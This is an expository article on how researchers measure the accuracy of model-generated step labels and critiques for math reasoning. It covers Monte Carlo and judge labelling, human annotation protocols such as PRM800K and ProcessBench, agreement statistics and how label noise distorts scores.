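# Measuring the accuracy of model-generated step feedback: human annotations, error-location benchmarks and downstream tests

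## Step labels, critiques and what it means for them to be accurate

A large language model usually answers a mathematical problem in a series of short written passages, called steps, that build on one another and lead to a final answer. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention, and developers mostly split the text by rule, at sentence ends or blank lines. A solution can have one wrong step and be sound everywhere else. It can also reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so checking only the final answer doesn't show which steps are correct.

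Finer feedback takes the form of step labels or critiques. A step label marks one step of a written solution as "correct" or "incorrect". A critique is a written assessment of what is wrong in a solution, where and why. The model or procedure that produces either is called the labeller. Researchers measure a labeller's accuracy by comparing its output with reference labels, usually human ones, which they treat as the truth.

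Step labels mostly serve as training data for process reward models. A reward model is trained to score text, so that developers can pick the best of several answers or reward a language model during training. An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions and released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained a PRM on these labels and used it to choose among sampled solutions to 500 held-out competition problems. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, a higher share than with an outcome reward model or a majority vote.

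Human step labels are expensive, especially for harder mathematics, which annotators need advanced training to follow. Lightman and colleagues could not easily afford to repeat the human labelling for their controlled comparisons, so they used their largest PRM to label the training data for smaller ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated step labels for roughly 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems without human annotators. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that feedback from AI models greatly reduces annotation costs but introduces biases, such as a model's preference for its own output or for an answer in a particular position.

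### How developers generate step labels

To produce a Monte Carlo label for a step, the developer takes a problem with a known answer and cuts off a solution after that step. A language model, the completer, writes N continuations from that point, each running to a final answer, and a program counts how many of them, K, match the known answer. Wang and colleagues turned this count into a label in two ways. Soft estimation uses the fraction K/N. Hard estimation marks the step correct if K is at least 1 and incorrect if K is 0. They set N at 8, used a completer with seven billion parameters and trained their PRM on the hard labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used much the same method in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, also with eight continuations per step. No human or model assesses the step itself. The fraction K/N is also only an estimate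 of the completer's true success rate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that a second batch of continuations from the same point can give a different K. If the true success rate is one half, eight continuations measure it with a standard error of about 0.18.

To produce a judge label, the developer gives a language model the problem and the solution, with instructions to assess the reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes prompts for a verdict on the entire solution, prompts for the location of the first wrong step, and prompts for a verdict on one step given those before it. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to verify, step by step, the 860,000 solutions for which they had already produced Monte Carlo labels. When a judge writes out its assessment before the verdict,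 as it often does, one run yields both a critique and a label. The procedure requires no continuations or known answer, but the label depends on the judge's mathematical ability and on the definition of an error in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods in consensus filtering, which keeps a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge labels place the error at the same step. The two methods don't measure quite the same thing, and the difference depends on what "correct" means.

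### Three meanings of "correct"

A step is locally valid if it contains no mistake of its own, given the steps it builds on. If an early step gives x = 2 where x should be 3, a later step that correctly doubles x to get 4 is locally valid. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call this an "accumulation error", meaning a locally valid step that rests on a wrong earlier one. A step with its own miscalculation or faulty inference has a "native error". To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers have a model list each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model checks the step's calculations on their own and its logic against those premises. An algorithm then traces the links between steps to find valid steps that depend on invalid ones.

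Prefix correctness is a stricter standard. A prefix is the problem together with all the steps up to a given point, and it is correct only if none of those steps contains an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels prefixes because, once an error occurs, later steps inherit it and their individual correctness is no longer well defined. The label y is 1 for a prefix with an error and 0 for one without, so as steps are added, y can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In the example above, the step that doubles x is locally valid, but its prefix is incorrect.

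Reachability is a different kind of property, under which a step counts as good if the right final answer can still be reached from it. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and Li and colleagues write it as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far. That probability also depends on the model that writes the rest of the solution, although the notation omits this. Strong and weak models have different chances of success from the same point. If reachability only required that a right answer be possible, it would be close to trivial, since a model that may retract earlier steps can in principle recover from any mistake.

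In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to reachability because they see the correctness of a step as a property of the reasoning, which should not change with the choice of completer. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a PRM, which assesses the current step, from a "value model", which forecasts future success, and argue that training on Monte Carlo labels mixes the forecast into the assessment. Wang and colleagues had already defended reachability by arguing that reasoning exists to reach a well-founded result, so a step from which one can reach it is a good step. They accept that this definition adds some noise but argue that it still trains a useful PRM. Both positions seem partly right. Reachability is the natural quantity for deciding which half-finished solution deserves more computation, but it is the wrong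 one if the developer wants to know whether step 4 contains a mistake.

Researchers do not reliably distinguish between predicting final success and judging whether a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains in a footnote that some researchers define process reward models (PRMs) as doing the first and others as doing the second. Lee and Hockenmaier, who use the terms "validity" and "utility", found that researchers commonly train a model on one kind of label and evaluate it on the other.

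Local validity and prefix correctness agree up to and including the first wrong step, because the first locally invalid step is also the one that makes the prefix incorrect. Researchers who only want to locate the first error can therefore avoid choosing between the two, and many do. Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step, and Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labeled "incorrect" from their Monte Carlo training data.

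After the first error the choice is unavoidable. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, requires a label on every step and so needs a rule. A later step with no new mistake is correct only if it does not use the earlier error as a "load-bearing premise", or if it actively corrects or abandons that error. Otherwise it counts as a propagated error. This is close to prefix correctness but not identical to it. A step that withdraws an earlier mistake is correct under the *AudioProcessBench* rule, yet the prefix that ends with it still contains an error. (Jia and colleagues set self-correcting solutions aside in their main definition and treat them separately.)

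Reachability can differ from both standards at any step, including the correct steps at the start, so a labeller can be accurate by one standard and wrong by another. A Monte Carlo labeller with unlimited samples would estimate reachability perfectly but could still mark a false step correct, because the completer often recovers from it. A judge that assessed local validity perfectly would still disagree with prefix labels on many steps after the first error.

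### A worked item: math-22

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions in *ProcessBench* and had human experts mark the first wrong step in each. In one example, math-22, the problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The right answer is 152, because 568° − 360° = 208° and cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°.

The solution, by a small model of 2024 called Qwen2-7B-Instruct, goes wrong on the way. ProcessBench numbers the steps from 0.

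| Step | What it claims | Locally valid? | Prefix correct? | Right answer reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a competent completer |
| 1 | cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a competent completer |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No | No | Only if a continuation withdraws the identity |
| 3 | cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Yes | No | Only if a continuation withdraws the identity |

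The identity in step 2 has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The human label for the item is therefore 2, and the solution's final answer is wrong. Anyone who accepts step 2 and continues from step 3 will get n = 28, which is in the permitted range, but cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 568° is about −0.88.

Two judges could give opposite verdicts on step 3 and both be right by their own instructions, because standards for validity differ. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true, and a labeller that checks each step on its own merits should mark it correct. Under Jia and colleagues' definition the step is "incorrect", because its prefix contains the false identity. Mukherjee and colleagues would classify it as an accumulation error. It has no label in ProcessBench, because Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of steps after the first error "ambiguous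 or debatable" and collected only the position of that error.

The label a Monte Carlo labeller gives step 2 depends on the completer. Suppose the completer recovers from the sign error in one continuation out of twenty. Hard estimation marks step 2 correct if at least one continuation recovers, and with eight continuations the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If the completer recovers half the time, the chance rises above 99%. So a better completer makes it more likely that the false identity is labelled correct. A weak completer can cause the opposite problem at step 1, which has no errors. If it produces the same false identity in all eight continuations, step 1 is labelled incorrect.

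The item also shows what a critique adds. Zheng and colleagues print one by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from late 2024. It places the first error at step 2, tests the identity on θ = 30°, finds that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and gives the correct version. A step label would have recorded only the location. But a critique also contains more claims that can be false. This one calls the identity cos(180° + θ) = −cos θ "not directly applicable here", although 208 is 180 + 28, so the identity directly gives cos 208° = −cos 28°. The critique is right about the location and the main reason for the error but wrong about this identity. Critique meta-evaluation covers such cases by assessing whether the claims in a critique are true and complete.

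### Measures of agreement

Once a researcher has decided what the labels mean and collected reference labels, a few standard measures describe how well a labeller matches them. Accuracy is the share of steps on which the labeller's label matches the reference label. Precision and recall concern the wrong steps, which are usually the ones of interest. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong according to the reference, and recall is the share of those wrong steps that the labeller flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low.

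Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement that would arise by chance. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if the two labellers assigned "correct" and "incorrect" at their usual rates but independently of each other. Then kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Raw accuracy is a poor guide in this field because most steps in most solutions are correct. If 90 of 100 steps are correct, a labeller that always answers "correct" agrees with the reference 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90% (1.0 × 0.9 for "correct" plus 0 × 0.1 for "incorrect"), so kappa is 0, as is recall on the wrong steps. A labeller that flags ten steps, six of them rightly, agrees with the reference on 92 steps, only two more. But its precision, recall and F1 on the wrong steps are all 0.6, and with chance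 agreement at 82%, its kappa is about 0.56.

The labeller that always answers "correct" has an F1 of about 0.95 if "correct" is the class to detect, so a reported F1 means little unless the reader knows which class it refers to. ProcessBench uses "F1" for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

Best-of-N tests a reward model further downstream, by its effect on final answers. For each test problem, the researcher samples N solutions from a language model, scores them with the reward model and checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The result is the percentage of problems for which that answer is right. A PRM gives one score per step, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining them. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Li and colleagues use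 the average for their standard PRM. The choice of rule depends on what the labels mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying is reasonable when each score is the probability that one step is right, but that a score learned from Monte Carlo labels is already a forecast of the whole solution's outcome, so a product would count overlapping forecasts repeatedly. Under any of these rules, the test checks only the final answer, so a flawed solution with a correct answer counts as a success, and giving it a low score does not improve the reward model's result.

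## How people label steps, and how far they agree

The people who produce reference labels work under instructions that vary between projects, and they often disagree with one another.

### Three annotation protocols

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had annotators check model-written solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each annotator saw the problem, the dataset's reference solution and the model's solution, and identified the first step with a "major mistake", if any. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the correct solution could not be reached without undoing it. Even a true statement could therefore be a major mistake if it led to a dead end.

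The researchers tested 91 candidates on four solutions each, chosen because three of the authors had agreed on the first major mistake, and admitted the 21 people who got at least three right. They then assigned 20% of the training problems to two annotators each and removed all the work of anyone whose agreement on those problems was below 75%. This excluded four of the 21, and a check of the disagreements found that those four had typically made the errors. The researchers also dropped problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. Together, these exclusions removed about a fifth of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For a smaller validation set of 162 solutions, two annotators labelled every solution and the authors settled disagreements. At first the researchers also asked for a corrected version of each wrong step, but the task was hard to specify and they had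 no easy way to compute agreement on the corrections.

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. According to the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and limited to computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, so the negative label covers false steps and also true steps that skip over a hard calculation.

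Lightman and colleagues gave each labeller 30 test questions before the main phase of the work. They had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect, and only people who agreed with these marks at least 75% of the time could continue. They then mixed 10 to 20 further test problems into each of ten rounds of labelling, dismissed labellers whose quality slipped too far, and wrote teaching material on the common mistakes. They describe no vote among labellers on individual solutions and report no rate of agreement between labellers.

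The 75% threshold for admitting labellers doesn't establish PRM800K's error rate, although Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from it that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. Most labellers presumably scored above the minimum, and someone who picks the wrong step in a ten-step solution may still have labelled eight or nine steps correctly. However, a 30-question test can also admit labellers whose true rate of agreement is below the threshold. If each question is scored as pass or fail, a labeller with a true rate of 70% has about a 28% chance of getting the required 23 right.

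ProcessBench contains much harder problems, many of them from mathematical olympiads, so Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and required them to pass an examination and a tutorial. The annotators again had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The guidelines list mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, such as a missing condition or justification for the last type, and annotators otherwise relied on their own expertise to decide. Even these annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made their work slower and worse. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but explicitly told them to still check the model's solution step by step.

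Zheng and colleagues first had three annotators label each solution independently. If the three didn't all give the same result, the researchers added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, stopping as soon as any three agreed. They discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed.

### How far annotators agree

The annotators who remained in the 2022 project named the same first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues note that these figures are slightly inflated, because they had used the same doubly labelled problems to remove the less reliable annotators. Annotators agreed much less on whether a solution with the right final answer was sound throughout. Raw agreement was still 87%, but kappa was only 0.34. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 80%, which is high because most solutions with a right answer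 are sound.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the solutions, because mistakes are often fairly clear-cut when the final answer is wrong but can be subtle when it is right. The training solutions came only from problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, while the evaluation used only solutions with right answers. The high figure is therefore for the easier task.

Disagreement of this size can be larger than the quantity a researcher wants to measure. Uesato and colleagues had pairs of annotators check 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems, and reported the share with at least one wrong step. For the best system, this share was 3.4% on average, 6.8% if one annotator's objection was enough, and 0.0% if both had to object. The worst system had 19.8% on average and 7.9% if both had to object, so the labels were enough to distinguish it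 from the best system but hardly enough to rank the best few. The researchers also print five randomly chosen solutions that an annotator had marked as flawed despite a correct answer. They disagree with the annotator about one, which had a blank step before its final answer.

ProcessBench shows how agreement changes with difficulty. Its problems come from four existing datasets, which run from grade-school word problems to olympiad level.

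| Dataset | Solutions with an error: first three agreed | Solutions with an error: needed a fifth annotator | Correct solutions: first three agreed | Correct solutions: needed a fifth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

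Experts agree less on erroneous solutions than on correct ones partly because of how the task is set up. They can mark a solution as error-free in only one way, but they can place an error at many different steps, and two experts who object to neighbouring steps count as disagreeing. This difference does not explain the decline in agreement from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, which appears among erroneous and correct solutions separately.

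These percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. Weighted by the size of each group, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark. Including the 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, on which the first three had almost by definition disagreed, lowers the figure to about 46%, even though the annotators had doctoral-level training and could see the reference solution.

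The disagreements also seem to cluster on certain solutions, which are evidently much harder to label than others. The first three annotators agreed on 47.8% of the retained erroneous Omni-MATH solutions. If every annotator had the same chance of giving the eventual label on every erroneous solution, and three wrong labels never matched, that chance would have to be about 76% to produce this figure. Four annotators would then settle 35% of the retained solutions, five would settle 17%, and the researchers would discard about 10% of the original set. In fact, four annotators settled 25.6% and five settled 26.6%, and the researchers discarded 30% of solutions across the whole benchmark, including those to easy problems.

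Annotators agree to a similar degree when they label the working process of coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps. For *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), two annotators independently looked for nine types of defect in 200 agent runs. Raw agreement ranged from 76% to 89%, depending on the defect, and kappa from 0.52 to 0.77. They agreed most on whether the agent had repeated a step.

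### What happens to disputed solutions

Discarding disputed solutions gives a researcher cleaner reference labels, because the labels that remain have broad support, but it also makes the benchmark easier. For example, a labeller that is right on 85% of the solutions annotators can settle and 50% of those they can't would score 85% on the benchmark. If the second group makes up 30% of all solutions, the labeller's overall accuracy is only 74.5%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their discards may have removed particularly challenging problems and biased the selection, but add that such problems may have been beyond their annotators anyway. That is a fair defence of the benchmark, but a developer who uses a labeller to produce training data can't discard the hard solutions in the same way, so the labeller will label those too.

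Uesato and colleagues removed annotators, which has a milder effect of this kind because the lost solutions are whatever those annotators happened to be working on. The exception is the problems they removed as ambiguous.

Voting also tends to miss subtle errors. If two of five experts find a real flaw and the other three overlook it, the ProcessBench rule records the solution as error-free. Among the 241 Omni-MATH solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, 6.2%, or about 15, needed a fifth annotator, so two of the five had given a different label. Those two may have been wrong. Zheng and colleagues could use the final answer to catch missed errors only when that answer was wrong. They discarded a solution if annotators had agreed that every step was correct but the final answer was wrong, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly at olympiad level.

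The alternative is to have someone decide each dispute. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical texts, notes that low agreement can mean that annotators often miss things, apply the wrong label or hold different views. It therefore treats an objection by an annotator or a language model as a candidate error and has an adjudicator decide whether the error is there. *ProcCtrlBench* also sends disputes to a third reviewer. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers 237 model-written solutions in physics and mathematics, the lead author settled disagreements between two separate reviews without seeing which review had proposed which label. Adjudication keeps the hard cases in the reference set, but their labels then rest on one person's judgement.

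### Conventions for steps after the first error

Datasets differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. ProcessBench leaves them unlabelled, and in the main phase of PRM800K the task ended at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues ended it there to make the comparison between a PRM and an outcome reward model more direct. For an incorrect solution, the step labels then add only the position of the first mistake to what an outcome label provides. They note that the two kinds of label also take similar human labour when the answer can't be easily checked, because deciding whether a solution is correct already requires finding its first mistake. Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators only for the first mistake, but they labelled that step and every later one as incorrect, because each label was meant to record whether all the steps so far were correct.

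Under the *AudioProcessBench* rule, a step after an error is wrong only if it makes a new mistake or relies on the earlier one, so a step that only restates the argument so far can still count as correct. This rule takes more work to apply than the others, because annotators have to trace which later steps use the error. Two models from different companies first labelled all the solutions. Where the models agreed completely, two people checked only a sample of 200 solutions, and they agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. Where the models disagreed, two people labelled the solution and a third settled disputes.

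The choice of convention can change a labeller's score a great deal. Suppose a ten-step solution has its only new mistake in step 4, and four of the six later steps use the mistaken result. One labeller might flag only step 4, while another flags steps 4 to 10, including the two that don't use the mistaken result.

| Convention | Reference labels | Accuracy if the labeller flags only step 4 | Accuracy if it flags steps 4 to 10 |
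|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first error | 3 correct, 1 wrong, 6 unlabelled | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mark all later steps wrong | 3 correct, 7 wrong | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Judge dependence on the error | 5 correct, 5 wrong | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Both labellers locate the error perfectly. Comparing step accuracies from two datasets with different conventions is therefore of little use unless both accuracies cover only the steps up to and including the first error.

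Even the position of the first error depends on the labeling rules when a solution contains a false statement that it never uses. The guidelines for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* count any false claim as an error, including one made while exploring an approach that the model later abandons. *AudioProcessBench* instructs its two model annotators to mark a false aside as correct if no later step relies on it and it does not appear in the final answer. The instructions attribute this exemption to ProcessBench, but Zheng and colleagues' published definition of an error contains no such exemption. The difference between the two rules matters most for reasoning models, which try and abandon many ideas before answering.

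### Neutral labels

Most labellers use two labels but PRM800K has three, so anyone who uses it as a reference has to decide how to count the neutral steps. Zheng and colleagues counted them as positive when they trained a PRM on the dataset. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which describes a PRM trained on separate types of error, does the same because it interprets a neutral step as free of errors but not optimal.

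That reading fits the labelling instructions, in which a neutral step is correct but makes no progress. It fits the main text of Lightman and colleagues less well, where a neutral label indicates ambiguity. The examples there are a poor suggestion that is technically still valid and a "subtly misleading" step, which counts as correct after the merger.

Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM to predict all three labels and decided how to count neutral only when they used it. With neutral counted as positive, the PRM's best-of-N result was the 78.2% mentioned earlier when they multiplied the step scores and 77.6% when they took the lowest. With neutral counted as negative, the results were 77.4% and 77.8%. The largest difference, 0.8 points, is four problems out of 500. The choice therefore hardly affects the best-of-N result, but this test doesn't show how it affects the accuracy of the labels,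 because it scores only final answers.

### How errors in the references distort a score

Suppose there are two possible labels for a step and one of them is true. Let a be the probability that the labeller gives the true label and r the probability that the reference does. The two labels match if both are right, or if both are wrong, because with only two labels to choose from, two wrong labels are the same. If the errors are independent, the expected agreement s is

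s = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

When a and r are both 0.9, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a labeller that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time.

A perfect labeller has a score of r, so the quality of the references sets a ceiling on the score of any labeller whose errors are independent of theirs. (A score above r is then a sign that something is wrong with the assumption.) Differences between labellers also shrink, by the factor 2r − 1. With references that are 90% accurate, labellers with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%, so a gap of ten points becomes one of eight. If r is known, one can reverse the distortion:

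a = (s − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1).

If two annotators are each right with probability r and their errors are independent, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Under these assumptions, the 87% agreement that Uesato and colleagues found on solutions with correct answers would mean that each annotator is right about 93% of the time. The 7% error rate would be about twice the share of flawed solutions that they estimated for their best system (3.4%).

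Mistakes in the reference labels distort precision and recall more when wrong steps are rare. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong and the reference mislabels 5% of steps at random. Of every 1,000 steps, the reference flags on average 47.5 of the 50 wrong ones and 47.5 of the 950 correct ones. A perfect labeller that flags exactly the 50 wrong steps will have a measured precision of 0.95, a measured recall of only 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.66.

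For first-error identification, the term (1 − a)(1 − r) has to be multiplied by the chance that two wrong results name the same step. This lowers the expected agreement in the example from 82% toward 81%.

### When the errors are correlated

Independence is a strong assumption, and the clustering of disputes in ProcessBench already counts against it. If some solutions are hard for everyone, labellers and annotators will tend to fail on the same ones. Let e be the probability that both are wrong about the same step. Then, whatever the correlation,

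s = a + r − 1 + 2e.

With a and r at 0.9, independence makes e equal to 0.01. But e can be anything from 0 to 0.1.

| Share of the labeller's errors that the reference also makes | e | Measured agreement | Accuracy according to the correction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 87.5% |
| One in ten (independent errors) | 0.01 | 82% | 90% |
| Half | 0.05 | 90% | 100% |
| All | 0.10 | 100% | 112.5%, which is impossible |

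The labeller's true accuracy is 90% in every row. If it shares half of its errors with the annotators, the correction makes it look perfect. Shared errors can also change rankings: a labeller that is 98% accurate with independent errors scores 88.4%, which is lower than the score of the 90% accurate labeller that shares half of its errors with the annotators. Noisy references therefore lower the scores of labellers whose errors differ from the annotators' and can raise the scores of labellers that make the same errors.

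The way researchers build a dataset can make labelling errors more correlated. ProcessBench showed all annotators of a given solution the same reference solution. Any mistake or unusual convention in it could mislead several of them at once, so three matching votes are weaker evidence than three independent ones. In *AudioProcessBench*, an error that both model annotators make enters the reference labels unless the solution is in the human sample. The researchers chose models from different families to reduce this risk. *Error Typing* had a language model re-examine steps that people had labelled negative in PRM800K, and dropped the samples in which the model found no fault. This may well remove human mistakes, but it also removes the cases in which the person was right and the model missed the error. A similar model would therefore look better than it is when measured against the remaining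 labels.

Correcting a published score requires the label error rate, r, but there seems to be no published re-annotation of PRM800K or ProcessBench that estimates it. Zheng and colleagues say only that some ProcessBench labels may be inaccurate, particularly at olympiad level. The missing error rate matters more as scores rise, because for models near the top of the scale, a few per cent of wrong labels could account for much of what looks like remaining error. The best model in Zheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, already had an average ProcessBench F1 of 87.9 in 2024.

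It takes less work to re-examine only the labels on which people and a model disagree. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) did this for the simpler question of whether a final answer is right. Eleven people produced 3,212 labels, and 97.5% of them matched a language model's. The researchers then reviewed the 80 mismatches. In some, the person or the model had misread the answer, and in others the answer was ambiguous enough that either label could be defended. The same procedure would reveal many wrong labels in a step-level benchmark, but it would miss errors that the annotators and the model share.

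## Checking generated labels directly against human labels

The most direct way to measure the accuracy of generated labels is to have people label some of the same steps. In a direct audit, the developer draws those steps from the generated training data, so the audit measures the accuracy of the labels that a reward model will learn from. Running the labeller on a set that people have already labelled is cheaper, but it tests the labeller on different solutions from those in the training data.

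### How a direct audit works

The developer first defines "correct" in writing for the annotators, including how it applies to steps after the first error. The developer then draws a random sample from the training data and has the annotators label it without seeing the generated labels. Two annotators should label at least part of the sample, so that the developer can measure how much they agree.

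The comparison uses a confusion matrix, which counts how often each generated label occurs with each human label. Wrong steps are usually rare, so a simple random sample contains few of them. Estimating a recall of about 65% to within five points requires about 350 wrong steps, which means labelling about 3,500 steps if one in ten is wrong. Sampling separately from the steps with each generated label, then correcting for the different sampling rates, is more efficient.

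Suppose a labeller marks 10% of the steps in a training set as wrong. The developer samples 300 steps with each label and shows annotators each step with everything that precedes it. The figures in brackets are the corresponding numbers per 1,000 steps of training data.

| | People say wrong | People say correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller says wrong | 240 (80) | 60 (20) |
| Labeller says correct | 15 (45) | 285 (855) |

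The labeller caught 240 of the 255 wrong steps in the sample, or 94%. That figure is far too high because steps marked correct make up half of the sample but 90% of the training data. The bracketed numbers correct for this, giving a recall of 64% (80 of 125), an accuracy of 93.5% and a kappa of about 0.68.

The result also needs a confidence interval. The 15 errors among 300 accepted steps are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%, and that uncertainty alone means recall could be between 53% and 75%. An audit can therefore estimate accuracy quite precisely but leave a very uncertain estimate of recall on wrong steps, which matters most for finding errors.

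If the developer samples whole solutions, the interval also has to allow for the similarity of steps within a solution. An annotator who misreads the problem may mislabel several steps at once, and so may the labeller. With n solutions of m steps each, and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same solution, the sample is worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent steps. Fifty solutions of four steps are worth 200 independent steps if ρ is 0 but only 50 if ρ is 1. When nobody has measured ρ, treating each solution as one observation is the cautious choice.

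### Using an existing human-labelled set

PRM800K already has far more human labels than most developers could pay for. Its annotators cannot have seen the labels being tested, and different labellers can be compared on the same data. But a labeller that does well on PRM800K may not do as well on the developer's own data. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained on 128,000 solutions by models from the Qwen2.5 family but checked their labelling method on PRM800K, whose solutions came from another model. The two sets may differ in the kinds of mistakes, the length of the steps and how hard the problems are for the completer.

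A judge may also have an advantage on a public dataset if it saw the human labels in training. The developer has to accept the dataset's conventions too, such as PRM800K's neutral labels. An existing dataset is therefore well suited to comparing labelling methods, but a direct audit gives a better estimate of a particular training set's error rate.

### How Monte Carlo labels go wrong

Hard estimation labels a step correct if at least one of N continuations succeeds. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability q, the step counts as correct with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

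| Chance that one continuation succeeds (q) | Marked correct, N = 4 | Marked correct, N = 8 | Marked correct, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The formula does not depend on whether the step is correct. If 20% of continuations from a wrong step still reach the right answer, the usual rule with eight continuations passes that step 83% of the time. If only 10% of continuations from a correct step succeed because the rest of the problem is hard, the rule marks that step wrong 43% of the time.

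Sampling more continuations makes the correct step less likely to be marked wrong, but it also makes the wrong step more likely to pass. With sixteen continuations, the correct step is marked wrong 19% of the time and the wrong step passes 97% of the time. A stricter threshold has the opposite effect. If the rule requires two successes out of eight, the wrong step passes about half the time and the correct step fails 81% of the time. No threshold can separate these two steps correctly, because the wrong one has the higher success rate.

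Errors on correct steps also accumulate over a solution. Suppose the first five steps of a correct solution to a hard problem each have a success rate of 20%, which gives each step a 0.83 chance of passing. The chance that all five pass is 0.83⁵, or about 40%, so in the other 60% of cases the labels mark an error where there is none.

Xie and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. In the first, the problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, and one step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. In the second, the same PRM gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. These scores come from a trained model, not from the labels, but they are what one would expect if the labels had both faults. For instance, a completer could easily factor 481 correctly after the wrong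 step and still reach the right answer.

A developer can also label a step by its effect on the success rate. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write software tests that expose a bug in a given program. A continuation succeeds if the resulting test triggers the bug and predicts the correct output. For most steps, the label is positive if the estimated success rate after the step is at least 90% of the estimate before it. This relative threshold makes some allowance for difficult problems, where all success rates are low.

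But the rule compares two noisy estimates. With eight continuations each, even a drop from eight successes to seven is more than 10%, so any decrease produces a negative label. If a correct step leaves the true success rate at one half, the second batch of continuations will still have fewer successes than the first about 40% of the time, and the step will be labelled negative by chance.

### Two audits of Monte Carlo labels

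In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with their own manual annotations of 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the manual ones on 86% of steps. Accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations, and they attributed the drop to false positives. The table above shows the same effect. If q is 20%, the chance of passing a wrong step rises from 59% to 83% as N goes from four to eight.

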